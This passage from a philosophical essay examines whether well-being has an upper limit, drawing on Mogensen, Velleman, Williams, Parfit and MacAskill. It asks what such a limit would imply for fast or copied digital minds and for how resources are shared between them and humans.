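Mogensen considers one way extra frames might matter. Consciousness may come in short bursts, with shorter gaps between them in a faster mind. If each burst lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, closing the gaps multiplies the time spent conscious by 1 + *y*/*x*. If the gaps are as long as the bursts, the fast mind would have at most twice as much conscious time as a human in 80 calendar years. At 7 units a year, its total would be at most 1,120 instead of 560,000. Mogensen adds that clock time is still the measure on this theory, since the fast mind gains by being conscious for more of it.

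He also denies that the simulated Simones are indistinguishable in a sense that settles the matter. To compare them, we must match the moments of one life with those of another. If we match them by the clock, ten minutes after the start one Simone is a newborn and another may be at school, so their experiences are easy to tell apart. If we match them by stage of life, we have assumed that subjective time is the right measure. If any matching will do, a one-second pain and a two-second pain come out equally bad for a mind with almost no memory that feels a perfectly uniform pain, because every moment of the shorter pain can be matched with an identical moment of the longer one. But the longer pain is surely worse.

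A defender of subjective time can avoid this last problem by counting physical events in the brain. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Mogensen's paper, titled *Welfare and felt duration*, a commenter imagines two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one of them in half the time. In a brain running at a constant speed, a two-second pain involves more events than a one-second pain, so it can be worse. The fast Simone goes through as many events as the slow one, so her life can be just as good.

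Counting events works well for copies of the same mind but less well for minds of different designs. Mogensen doubts that the amounts of thinking in two very different minds can be measured in a common unit. Comparing the two amounts may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The claim that a sped-up copy of a human mind would have a thousand times as much life is therefore better supported than the same claim about a mind that works nothing like ours.

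Measuring well-being by clock time also implies that slowing people down could make them vastly better off, which is hard to believe. If an engineer runs Simone's simulation a thousand times slower than her original life, it lasts 80,000 calendar years. At 7 units per calendar year, its total is 560,000, although it never has a thought or feeling that the original Simone lacked. Even if a very slow simulation would be unconscious in the gaps between its steps, one that held each state until the next would have no gaps. In any case, using clock time doesn't preserve a ceiling on the well-being in a whole life, because software can run for a very long time.

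Speed also has advantages to which Mogensen's argument does not apply. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster can learn more and finish more projects in a calendar year, even if its pleasures count for no more than a human's. An objective-list theorist could accept the argument and still expect the fast mind to have a much better life, unless knowledge and achievement level off early.

### Stories, improvements and endings

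*Holists* about lifetime well-being deny that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) compares two lives with the same good and bad times in opposite orders. One begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, while the other begins with a blissful childhood and ends in misery. He thinks most people would call the first life better, even though the moments of both lives add up to the same total.

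Velleman thinks the value of a period depends on how it relates to the rest of a life, not simply on how late it comes. A politician who knew nothing else about his life would probably be indifferent between ten years of power in his thirties and ten in his fifties. But he would care whether those years rewarded a long struggle or came before a humiliating fall. Velleman also says that ten unhappy years of marriage seem less of a loss if the couple come through them to a happy marriage than if they divorce and are equally happy with other people.

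He concludes that people have two separate interests, one in faring well at each moment and the other in having a good life, and that how good a life is can't be calculated from how well each moment goes. Someone with a few good weeks left may reasonably be willing to die sooner if living on would give their life a worse ending. If he is right, 80,000 pleasant years might make a digital mind's life no better as a whole than 80 would, just as a thousand extra pleasant chapters wouldn't improve a novel.

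This is a reason not to call the fast digital mind's life "a thousand times better", but it doesn't put a ceiling on how good that life can be. A long life can contain stories that no human life could, such as two friends making up a quarrel after three thousand years. Velleman also denies that the interest in a good life overrides the interest in good moments. Even if the value of those moments can't be summed, the digital mind fares well at a thousand times as many of them as a human does.

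Velleman takes a more extreme view of animals. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care which sequence of moments it has. He infers that a cow fares well or badly only at particular moments, and that its well-being at those moments doesn't combine into any total. On this view, the long-lived oyster never overtakes Haydn, because its life has no total to compare with his. The life of a digital mind with no idea of its own future would have no total either.

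But this view also implies that a year of agony is no worse for a cow than an hour of agony followed by a year in a meadow. Velleman can say that the cow in the meadow is better off at each moment after the first hour, but not that the meadow year is better for the cow overall, which it surely is.

Fletcher surveys several other holist views, and it is easy to check what they would do to the totals in the example:

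- Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm think that improvement is good in itself and decline is bad. On a simple version, each unit gained adds 1 and each unit lost subtracts 1, so everything cancels except the difference between the end and the start. On a scale from 0 to 10, this bonus can't exceed 10 in a life of any length.
- Michael Slote thinks that years in the prime of life count for more than childhood or old age. A digital mind might spend its whole life in its prime.
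- Dorsey and Kauppinen think that later events can change how good an earlier moment was. In Dorsey's example, O. J. Simpson's public downfall made it less good for him, at the time, to win the Heisman Trophy, a prize for college football. The moments still add up once we have corrected them.

Fletcher himself proposes that how well people fare at the end of their lives counts for more than how they fare at any other point. Part of his case concerns young people killed in accidents. He thinks it is better for them to have gone from deprivation to early triumph than the reverse, even if they never reached their prime or finished any story. If the last year counts ten times as much, the human's total rises from 560 to 623 and the digital mind's from 560,000 to 560,063. Giving the ending more weight would change these figures more, but as long as the other years keep adding something, a long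 enough life can still pass any total.

Bramble rejects the assumption behind all these views that people can fare well or badly at a moment or over a year. He argues that lifetime well-being is the only kind. If he is right, a cap of 10 units a year isn't a cap on well-being, and any ceiling would have to apply to lives directly. His thesis doesn't set such a ceiling, since it only concerns whether moments, years or lives can have a level of well-being.

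### The tedium of immortality

Bernard Williams gave the best-known reason for thinking that a life can run out of value. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek and an opera by Leoš Janáček. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She is now bored and cold, and she refuses to take it again.

Williams explains her state by distinguishing two sorts of desire. We have some desires only on the assumption that we will be alive, such as the desire not to have toothache next year. Others, which he calls *categorical*, give us a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. Williams thought that a person whose character stayed the same would eventually use up her categorical desires, and would then have no reason to go on living.

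Samuel Scheffler objects that this isn't really an argument about immortality, because it applies just as much to a very long life, according to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). That makes the argument more relevant to a mind that lives 80,000 subjective years, which is still mortal. If every mind ran out of reasons to live after 342 subjective years, the best possible life would be 342 years at the cap, for a total of 3,420. That would be a genuine ceiling on whole lives, but not a very high one, since it is only about six times the flourishing human's 560.

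However, Elina's story gives no reason to expect the same figure for every mind. She was unusually isolated, since the people around her aged and died, and boredom is one of the limits that Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to loosen. Williams's reply to this sort of suggestion is that people sometimes fail to be bored because they aren't noticing enough. If the thousandth identical party really is tedious, a mind that still adores it is missing something. This is a good point about a mind that goes to the same party for ever, but it is much weaker against a mind that keeps finding new things to do.

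In *Must immortality be boring?*, an episode of the podcast Mortality Matters, the philosopher John Martin Fischer argues that immortality would be neither worse than mortality nor much different from it. He is known for distinguishing pleasures that exhaust themselves, like climbing a mountain once to prove that one can, from repeatable ones like good food and music, which stay enjoyable if spaced out. Other critics of Williams add that a categorical desire can come back. Someone sick of chess, for example, may long to play again after fifty years without it.

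These replies make it plausible that some very long lives would stay enjoyable. But someone who defends a ceiling can accept this and still doubt that the ten-thousandth good dinner makes the life as a whole any better.

### Repeating a good day

Boredom makes people worse off while they are bored, so the additive view already counts it. To discount for repetition is also to claim that a good day adds less to a life that already contains many like it, even if the day is just as enjoyable. Velleman gives this claim some support. He notes that two egg rolls on a plate are worth less than twice as much as one, and argues that being well off on two occasions needn't be twice as good as being well off on one. His reason is that we judge how well someone is doing at a moment without considering how that moment interacts with the rest of the life.

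Velleman doubts that any formula could capture these interactions, but a simple one is enough to illustrate what a discount would do. Suppose that a life consists of similar years, each of which counts for 99% as much as the one before. At 7 units a year, an endless life is worth

7 + 6.93 + 6.86 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.99) = 700

An endless life is then only finitely good. How far it is above a human life depends heavily on the rate:

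| Each year counts, compared with the last | 80 years at 7 | Endless life at 7 | Endless life at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 560 | no limit | no limit |
| 99.9% | 538 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 387 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 70 | 70 | 100 |

At a rate of 90%, a human who lives to 80 has had nearly all the good that an endless life at the same level could provide. At 99.9%, the best endless life is more than eighteen times as good as the human one. No evidence favors any one of these rates.

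The discount should also apply only to years that are alike, so a mind could avoid it by living in new ways. If there are 1,000 kinds of good year, and each year of a kind counts 99% as much as the previous one of that kind, the ceiling at 10 units a year rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000. It is as hard to settle whether new ways of living would ever run out as it is to settle whether truths worth knowing would.

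A digital mind with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, so if it lived for ever, it would eventually run out of new ones. But even with one megabyte of memory, the number of possible states has about 2.4 million digits. No actual life could go through that many, and an engineer could raise the limit by adding memory.

The best reason to accept a discount is a comparison between two minds that each live for a thousand years. One has a varied life, while the other repeats the same perfect day and forgets it each night. Both enjoy every day equally. Many people would much rather be the first. But the second mind could fairly ask why today should be worth less to it because of a past day that it can't remember and that didn't spoil this one.

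Pain makes the discount harder to defend. If repeated pains also counted for 1% less each year, the thousandth year of torture would matter less than a twenty-thousandth as much as the first, which is monstrous. The natural alternative, discounting only the good things, has its own problem. Suppose that each year of a life contains 8 units of pleasure and 1 of pain. After a little over 200 years, the discounted pleasure of a new year is worth less than its pain, so every further year makes the life worse. The person would then have a reason to end their life, although each year felt exactly as good as the first.

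### Whether one subject lasts that long

Someone could also escape boredom by acquiring new tastes and aims every few centuries. Williams doubted that this would give her a reason to want immortality, because a future with no place for her present aims might not attract her. The future person might not even be her, in which case the 560,000 units in the example don't belong to any one subject.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* distinguishes direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, from overlapping chains of such connections. A mind in its last year might remember nothing of its first, but a chain could still link the two because each year it remembered many experiences from the year before. If such a chain is enough for one subject to survive, the fast mind's whole lifetime total can belong to a single subject.

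Suppose instead that survival requires direct connections, and that these last for 200 subjective years. The software then contains 400 subjects, one after another. Each has 1,400 units of well-being, or 2,000 at the cap, and even 2,000 is less than four times the human's total. Memories and intentions actually fade gradually, so the divisions between subjects would not be this sharp, but the example shows how a limit on how long a subject lasts could limit its lifetime well-being even if the software ran for ever.

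To make a subject last, an engineer can store its memories in software without losing them, and could keep its basic character stable while its interests changed. If Williams is right, though, the subject would have to change enough to avoid boredom without becoming someone else. Humans seem to manage this for eighty years, but nobody knows whether a mind could do it for 80,000.

If an exact copy of a mind is the same person as the original, a thousand copies running at ordinary speed would give that person 80,000 subjective years in 80 calendar years. But the copies would soon have different experiences, and it is hard to see how a pleasure that one of them feels in Lisbon benefits another in Oslo.

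If a long-running mind is a series of subjects, what is lost depends on the theory of well-being. The loss is smallest on the share view, because a subject with all its desires satisfied has a well-being of 1 whether it lasts for a year or a million. On the balance view, each subject has only its own satisfactions, so none has the enormous total. A desire about the distant future might be satisfied only after the subject who had it was gone, and desire theorists disagree about whether that would benefit the subject.

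Achievement is reduced more, because a 10,000-year project would be divided among fifty subjects, and the first would not live to see it finished. Friendship also depends on a shared history, which a new subject would not yet have. Knowledge is the easiest good to pass on, because each subject could inherit its predecessor's memory. The last of the 400 subjects might live for only 200 subjective years and still begin with nearly 80,000 years of learning.

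## How far a ceiling would lie above human lives, and what it would block

A limit on how long a subject lasts, or on how much repeated goods can add, would put a ceiling on lifetime well-being. But digital minds could still fare vastly better than we do unless flourishing humans were already close to that ceiling. Most arguments for a ceiling don't show how close humans are to it.

### Why a ceiling at the human level would be a coincidence

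Shulman and Bostrom imagine a range of minds, from tiny insect-like ones to superintelligences with more computing power than today's entire human population. Larger minds take more resources to build and presumably can have more welfare. A fixed amount of resources would produce the most welfare in vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed, and in a few giant minds if it grows faster. Human-sized minds are the best use of those resources only if the relationship happens to change at about our size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a somewhat unlikely coincidence. Even then, human brains might not have the best structure. Much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem no less aware than people with perfect sight.

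This argument concerns how efficiently a mind turns resources into welfare, but a similar one applies to the highest level of welfare a mind can reach. Suppose we know only that the ceiling is somewhere between the level of a flourishing human and a million times that level, and that each of the six tenfold ranges is equally likely. The chance that the ceiling is less than twice the human level is then about 5%. This figure depends on the starting assumption, and a narrower range would raise it. But anyone who puts the ceiling just above the best human lives needs a reason for not putting it ten or ten thousand times higher.

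Shulman and Bostrom concede that it would be more natural for well-being to peak near the human level if it is anchored in human experience or human nature. Perfectionists who equate the good life with the full development of human capacities can explain why some people come close to it, since it consists of things humans can do. But this ideal sets a ceiling only for humans, and a broader ideal that also covered digital minds would give no reason to expect humans to come close to it.

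The share view of desires better explains why human lives would be close to the ceiling. Someone who gets most of what they want is near the maximum of 1, whatever they want, and people tend to give up desires they can't satisfy. If a flourishing human is at 0.9 and a life barely worth living is at 0.5, the room left above the flourishing human is 0.1, a quarter of the 0.4 between those two lives. But the same reasoning puts Anna, who wants only to lie in bed, at the very top, which is a problem for the share view.

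An objective-list theorist has no such explanation. If the value of knowledge and friendship levels off, theorists have to judge where it does so, and they can draw only on human lives. A theorist who feels that the best human lives already contain nearly all the good there is may be unable to picture more.

There is also some evidence that humans fall well short of the maximum for pleasure, which most objective lists include. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal can lose all its future chances to reproduce within moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating can gain it nearly as much. Selection for extreme pains was therefore stronger than selection for extreme pleasures. An engineer might build a mind whose best pleasures are as intense as our worst torments.

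In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, the author doubts that the most intense possible pleasure can differ between minds. The author thinks one of the best ways to compare pleasures across individuals implies that every conscious mind has the same maximum. A commenter replied that one person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as their best pleasure, and another's 40 times. No scale could then give both people the same maximum, minimum and zero point. The author conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of the idea.

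### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years after the creation of the first digital mind, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean 23.1%, and the most common answer 0%.

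Someone could estimate a share of 7.5% without dismissing super-beneficiaries. If every mind fared in proportion to its capacity, minds with 1,000 times human capacity would produce that share even if they made up only about one in 12,000 minds. Some participants thought that super-beneficiaries would account for either nearly all digital welfare or almost none. Someone who gave the first outcome a 7.5% chance might answer 7.5% without expecting the actual share to be close to that.

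Answers to the question reflect beliefs about timing as well as possibility. Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, so they were forecasting the state of the world in 2050 at the latest. Some sceptics thought the necessary breakthroughs would take longer than ten years. Others thought companies would have little reason to build such minds, since many smaller systems would be cheaper and easier to manage. Someone who held either opinion could answer 0% while believing that well-being has no upper limit.

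Two other reasons for scepticism do bear on a ceiling. Some participants expected welfare capacity to grow more slowly than computing power, because a cleverer mind might make finer distinctions between its states without feeling any of them more strongly. If so, high levels of welfare would need much more computing power, but this doesn't rule them out. Others doubted that "1,000 times the welfare capacity" means anything when the minds being compared are very different.

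On the other side, participants saw no clear limit on how much welfare a digital mind could have. They also mentioned that utilitarians might build such minds deliberately, and that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. They added that minds on faster hardware could have ordinary experiences at a much higher rate, so a person could give a high answer even if they thought no moment could be better than the best human ones.

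Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important, but such people needn't expect any single mind to be superhumanly well off. The participants' median estimate was that, within five years of the first digital mind, all digital minds together would have as much welfare capacity as a billion humans. They expected digital minds to be numerous more than they expected any one of them to be exceptionally well off.

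### Reaching a human level cheaply

Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries by how efficiently they turn resources into well-being, so a mind can be one without faring better than anyone else. Suppose that the ceiling is 100, a flourishing human is at 60, and keeping the human there takes 1,000 units of resources a year. A digital mind needs only one unit a year to stay at 60. The resources that support one human could then support a thousand digital minds, with a total well-being of 60,000, a thousand times the human's. Raising all of them to the ceiling would less than double that total, to 100,000.

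Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be cheap because computer hardware has become enormously cheaper and virtual goods cost less than houses and transport. Digital minds also needn't suffer from disease, ageing or pollution. The *Questions* post objects that, beyond the trend in hardware prices, they give little evidence that digital minds would be cheap to keep alive. This is a fair criticism of any particular figure, including the thousandfold difference above. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ratio, since at a tenth of the human cost, the resources that support one human would still support ten digital minds at the human level.

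Such populations may not be far off. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimated that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, so some of the systems counted might have no well-being. Judging by this estimate, computing power is unlikely to limit their number. Shiller thinks the number will depend more on how comfortable people are with AI friends, assistants and game characters that resemble persons.

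### What one capped mind can claim, and what a population can

A ceiling limits what anyone could owe to a single mind. If well-being can't go below 0 or above 100, no mind can gain more than 100 from any transfer. At least if only total well-being counts, one mind's gain can then never justify a transfer that lowers the well-being of more than ten humans by 10 each. Nozick's utility monster is impossible on these assumptions. A mind already at or near the ceiling would also usually gain far less from extra resources than a poor human would.

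The floor matters here as well as the ceiling, because a mind far enough below 0 could still have an overwhelming claim to relief.

Even if a ceiling limits how much each mind can gain, a population of capped minds can have enormous claims, because copying can greatly increase their number. A thousand minds at 0 could gain 100,000 between them, enough to outweigh a loss of 10 for each of nearly ten thousand people. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a government has a million units a year to distribute as a universal basic income. A human needs 1,000 units a year to survive, and a digital mind needs one. If there are 500 humans and no digital minds, everyone gets 2,000 units and lives comfortably. If there are also 999,500 digital minds, an equal stipend is one unit each, so the digital minds survive and the humans don't. Distributing the money according to benefit wouldn't help the humans,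 since a unit buys a year of life for a digital mind and less than nine hours for a human. Both results hold even if no digital mind fares better than a human.

The *Questions* post points out that many states pay disabled people extra benefits without discriminating unfairly against anyone else, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. That seems fair, but paying every human 1,000 units and every digital mind one unit would take nearly 1.5 million units, and the government has only a million.

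Limiting the number of copies would help more. Shulman and Bostrom compare digital minds to imaginary humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Societies would probably make such parents post a bond to cover each child's needs, or limit births by issuing a fixed number of permits. If such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for software. People who think there is no moral reason to create happy lives can also deny any duty to make the copies, but their view gives no reason to ignore copies that already exist.

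A digital mind may have a stronger claim to continued life than a human at the same level of well-being. Companies might routinely delete older minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. A deleted mind could be psychologically mature and capable of living for centuries, yet have existed for only a week. A ceiling on its well-being in any week would not make the loss of those centuries smaller.

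A ceiling would limit the total well-being of a population of exact copies if all the copies were one subject. If that subject's well-being couldn't go above 100, running more copies would eventually add no well-being. But counting subjects is difficult even without copying. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might provide conversations for a hundred people's virtual friends, and counts these friends by the relationships they occupy, which would make them a hundred minds. For copies that lead separate lives, counting many subjects seems closer to the truth than counting one.

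### A ceiling on the value of a whole future

Limiting a population's claims requires a bound on the combined value of many lives, which a cap on each life doesn't provide. If nobody can rise above 100 units of well-being, ten billion lives can contain a trillion units, and twice as many lives can contain two trillion. Conversely, a bound on the value of a future doesn't limit how good any life in it can be for the person living it.

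William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine such bounds in *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay in the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025). The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any time, who live at peace and do almost anything they want. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, this utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best possible future, which would extend across some 20 billion galaxies. On that view, a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed utopia. Many people find this absurd, which is one reason to think that value is bounded.

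MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the most obvious bound, one on the value of the whole universe, would make hardly any practical difference. The universe probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, so whatever we do changes its total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Two trillion extra happy minds would then be almost exactly twice as valuable as one trillion. A bound affects our choices only if it applies to the difference our own civilisation makes and is low enough for us to get near it.

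With a low bound of this kind, the common-sense utopia could be worth most of what is achievable, and trillions of further digital minds would add little. But the theory also has to combine good and bad lives. Suppose it bounds goods and bads separately, and one star system of flourishing gets halfway to the upper bound. If bads count in the same way, one star system of misery cancels half the value of a civilisation that flourishes around 10^22 other stars. One could instead subtract the bads from the goods before applying the bound. But then adding a single happy solar system to a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happy galaxies elsewhere, would take it from worthless to mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this strange and consider separate bounds more natural, but with separate bounds even a tiny proportion of misery can keep a future from being mostly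 great.

They also object that bounding the difference we make can lead us to rank one option below another even when the first gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

*Beyond Existential Risk* finds inadequate the argument that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless because any civilisation that survived would end up close to the bound. A bound therefore may not make our choices simpler in this way.

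### Copies that add less and less

MacAskill's bound in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, has a different rationale that directly concerns copying. If only the amount of well-being matters, the best use of resources is to find the kind of mind that produces well-being most efficiently and run identical copies of it forever. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

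Two widely accepted principles imply that a world of identical lives can be better than a world of very good and very different ones. If everyone in the varied world were raised to the level of the best-off person, the world would improve, since everyone would be at least as well off as before and most would be better off. If everyone were then replaced with copies of the person who was originally best off, every life would still be at that level. So if only levels matter, the world of copies is as good as the improved world and better than the original one. MacAskill thinks the original world was better.

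On his view, similar experiences share a limited amount of value. For example, a three-by-three grid could represent nine types of experience, one per cell. An experience spreads its well-being equally over its own cell and the cells touching it. A cell that receives *x* units is worth *x*/(*x* + 1), which never reaches 1, and the value of the world is the sum of the cells' values. The cell in the middle of the top row has five neighbours, so an experience there with 18 units of well-being puts 3 units into each of six cells. Each of those cells is worth 0.75, for a total of 4.5.

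| What the world contains | Value of the world |
|---|---|
| One experience of 18 units | 4.5 |
| The same, plus an exact copy | 5.1 |
| The same, plus an equally good experience in the middle of the bottom row | 7.1 |
| A thousand exact copies | 5.998 |
| One experience of 18,000 units | 5.998 |

The last two rows are equal, so the bound limits the contribution of one extremely happy mind exactly as much as that of a thousand happy copies. But the mind with 18,000 units is still a thousand times better off than the mind with 18, because the view limits only how much a mind's happiness adds to the world.

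MacAskill doesn't expect saturation to begin so early in reality. He suggests that value might rise almost linearly until there are enormous numbers of near-duplicates. In his illustration, it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit. Billions of identical digital minds would then count for almost exactly as much as if there were no limit. The view gives a reason not to fill the galaxies with copies of one mind, but it doesn't help the government with the basic income.

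Paolo Lammens rejects the starting point in a comment on the summary that MacAskill (2026) posted as *The Saturation View*. He argues that people who prefer the varied world are imagining that they would be bored in the other one. The description of the two worlds rules this out, because it fixes everyone's well-being. I think imagined boredom explains some of the intuition but not all of it, since one can regret that a wonderful kind of experience never occurs without thinking anybody is bored.

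Tobias Häberli raises a more serious objection in the same discussion. If there are already enough people with similar experiences, even on planets we could never observe, another deep and happy life adds almost nothing to the value of the world. Another person's torture would also hardly make the world worse, though it is just as bad for the victim. MacAskill calls this the problem of cheap suffering and regards it as the main objection to his view. He could leave the badness of suffering unbounded, but then a tiny chance of a vast amount of suffering would outweigh any utopia.

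Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that MacAskill structures his map of experiences to produce the rankings he finds intuitively plausible, and he admits this. That is a reasonable way to look for a consistent theory, but it means the bound is not independent evidence that further happy lives matter less.

### Uncertainty between theories

Since no theory of well-being is certain, people may have to choose without knowing whether there is a ceiling. Theories without one then have a large advantage. Suppose that some resources could support either two flourishing humans at 60 each or one large digital mind. If well-being has a ceiling, the mind would be at 100. If it doesn't, the mind would be at 60 million. Someone who is 99.9% sure that there is a ceiling would expect the mind's well-being to be

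0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 60,000,000 ≈ 60,100

That is about five hundred times the humans' combined 120. Even if the chance that there is no ceiling were one in a million, the mind's figure would still be higher, at about 160. Being nearly certain that there is a ceiling therefore makes almost no difference to the decision. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the method, since by the same reasoning an arbitrarily unlikely theory could determine the decision if its numbers were large enough.

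The calculation assumes that a unit of well-being is worth the same on both theories. One can instead normalise the theories so that the same amount is at stake on each, counting the digital mind's level as 1 on both. The two humans are then worth 1.2 if there is a ceiling and 0.000002 if there isn't. As one would expect, the choice now depends on how likely a ceiling is, and the humans have the greater expected value if the chance of one is above about 83%.

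But on this way of normalising, if engineers discovered how to build a mind a thousand times better off still, the theory without a ceiling would, oddly, get a thousandth of its former weight in choices that affect only ordinary humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same criticism about futures. In the early twentieth century, astronomers learned that the reachable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. It would be absurd if that discovery had cut the weight of a theory on which value is unlimited to less than a billionth of what it was in choices about things of a known size.

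There are other ways to normalise the theories. One gives every theory the same variance in value across possible futures. Another compares theories in pairs and fixes a common unit wherever the two seem to agree. For example, a theory that bounds only goods agrees with a wholly unbounded theory about how bad suffering is.

They then compare the methods on one choice, dividing their confidence equally among a theory with no bounds, one that bounds only how good a future can be, and one that bounds both goods and bads. A cautious option gives a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A bolder option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

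| What the theories have in common | Result |
|---|---|
| The distance from extinction to the best feasible future | The cautious option is far better, and the bold one is worse than extinction |
| Variance | The cautious option is slightly better |
| Units fixed by comparing pairs of theories | The bold option is far better |

The bold option does so badly in the first row because one theory has no lower bound, and on that theory a 10% chance of dystopia outweighs everything else. An unbounded theory can therefore dominate a decision by assigning enormous disvalue to bad outcomes, as well as enormous value to good ones.

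MacAskill and Moorhouse find the second and third methods the most plausible. On both, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger if value is unbounded, so unbounded theories still tend to have more influence on choices about good futures. One reply they mention is that defenders of an unbounded theory who didn't yet know what the universe was like would want most of their influence in universes where far more value was possible than in ours. They might then agree to have very little influence here. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no firm conclusion about which method is right.

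It may be possible to avoid all of these methods. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans, partly as a hedge against moral error. By the standard of total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They think it might also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds could make the economy so much larger. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times the size of today's.

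*Questions* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not explaining why humans would lose so little, and notes that Bostrom has elsewhere suggested that future humans might find expensive new ways to reach very high well-being. The compromise therefore works best if human well-being has a ceiling. If well-being levels off at a modest level of wealth, people can give up nearly everything beyond that level and lose almost nothing. Otherwise, a 0.01% share could leave humans far worse off than they might have been.
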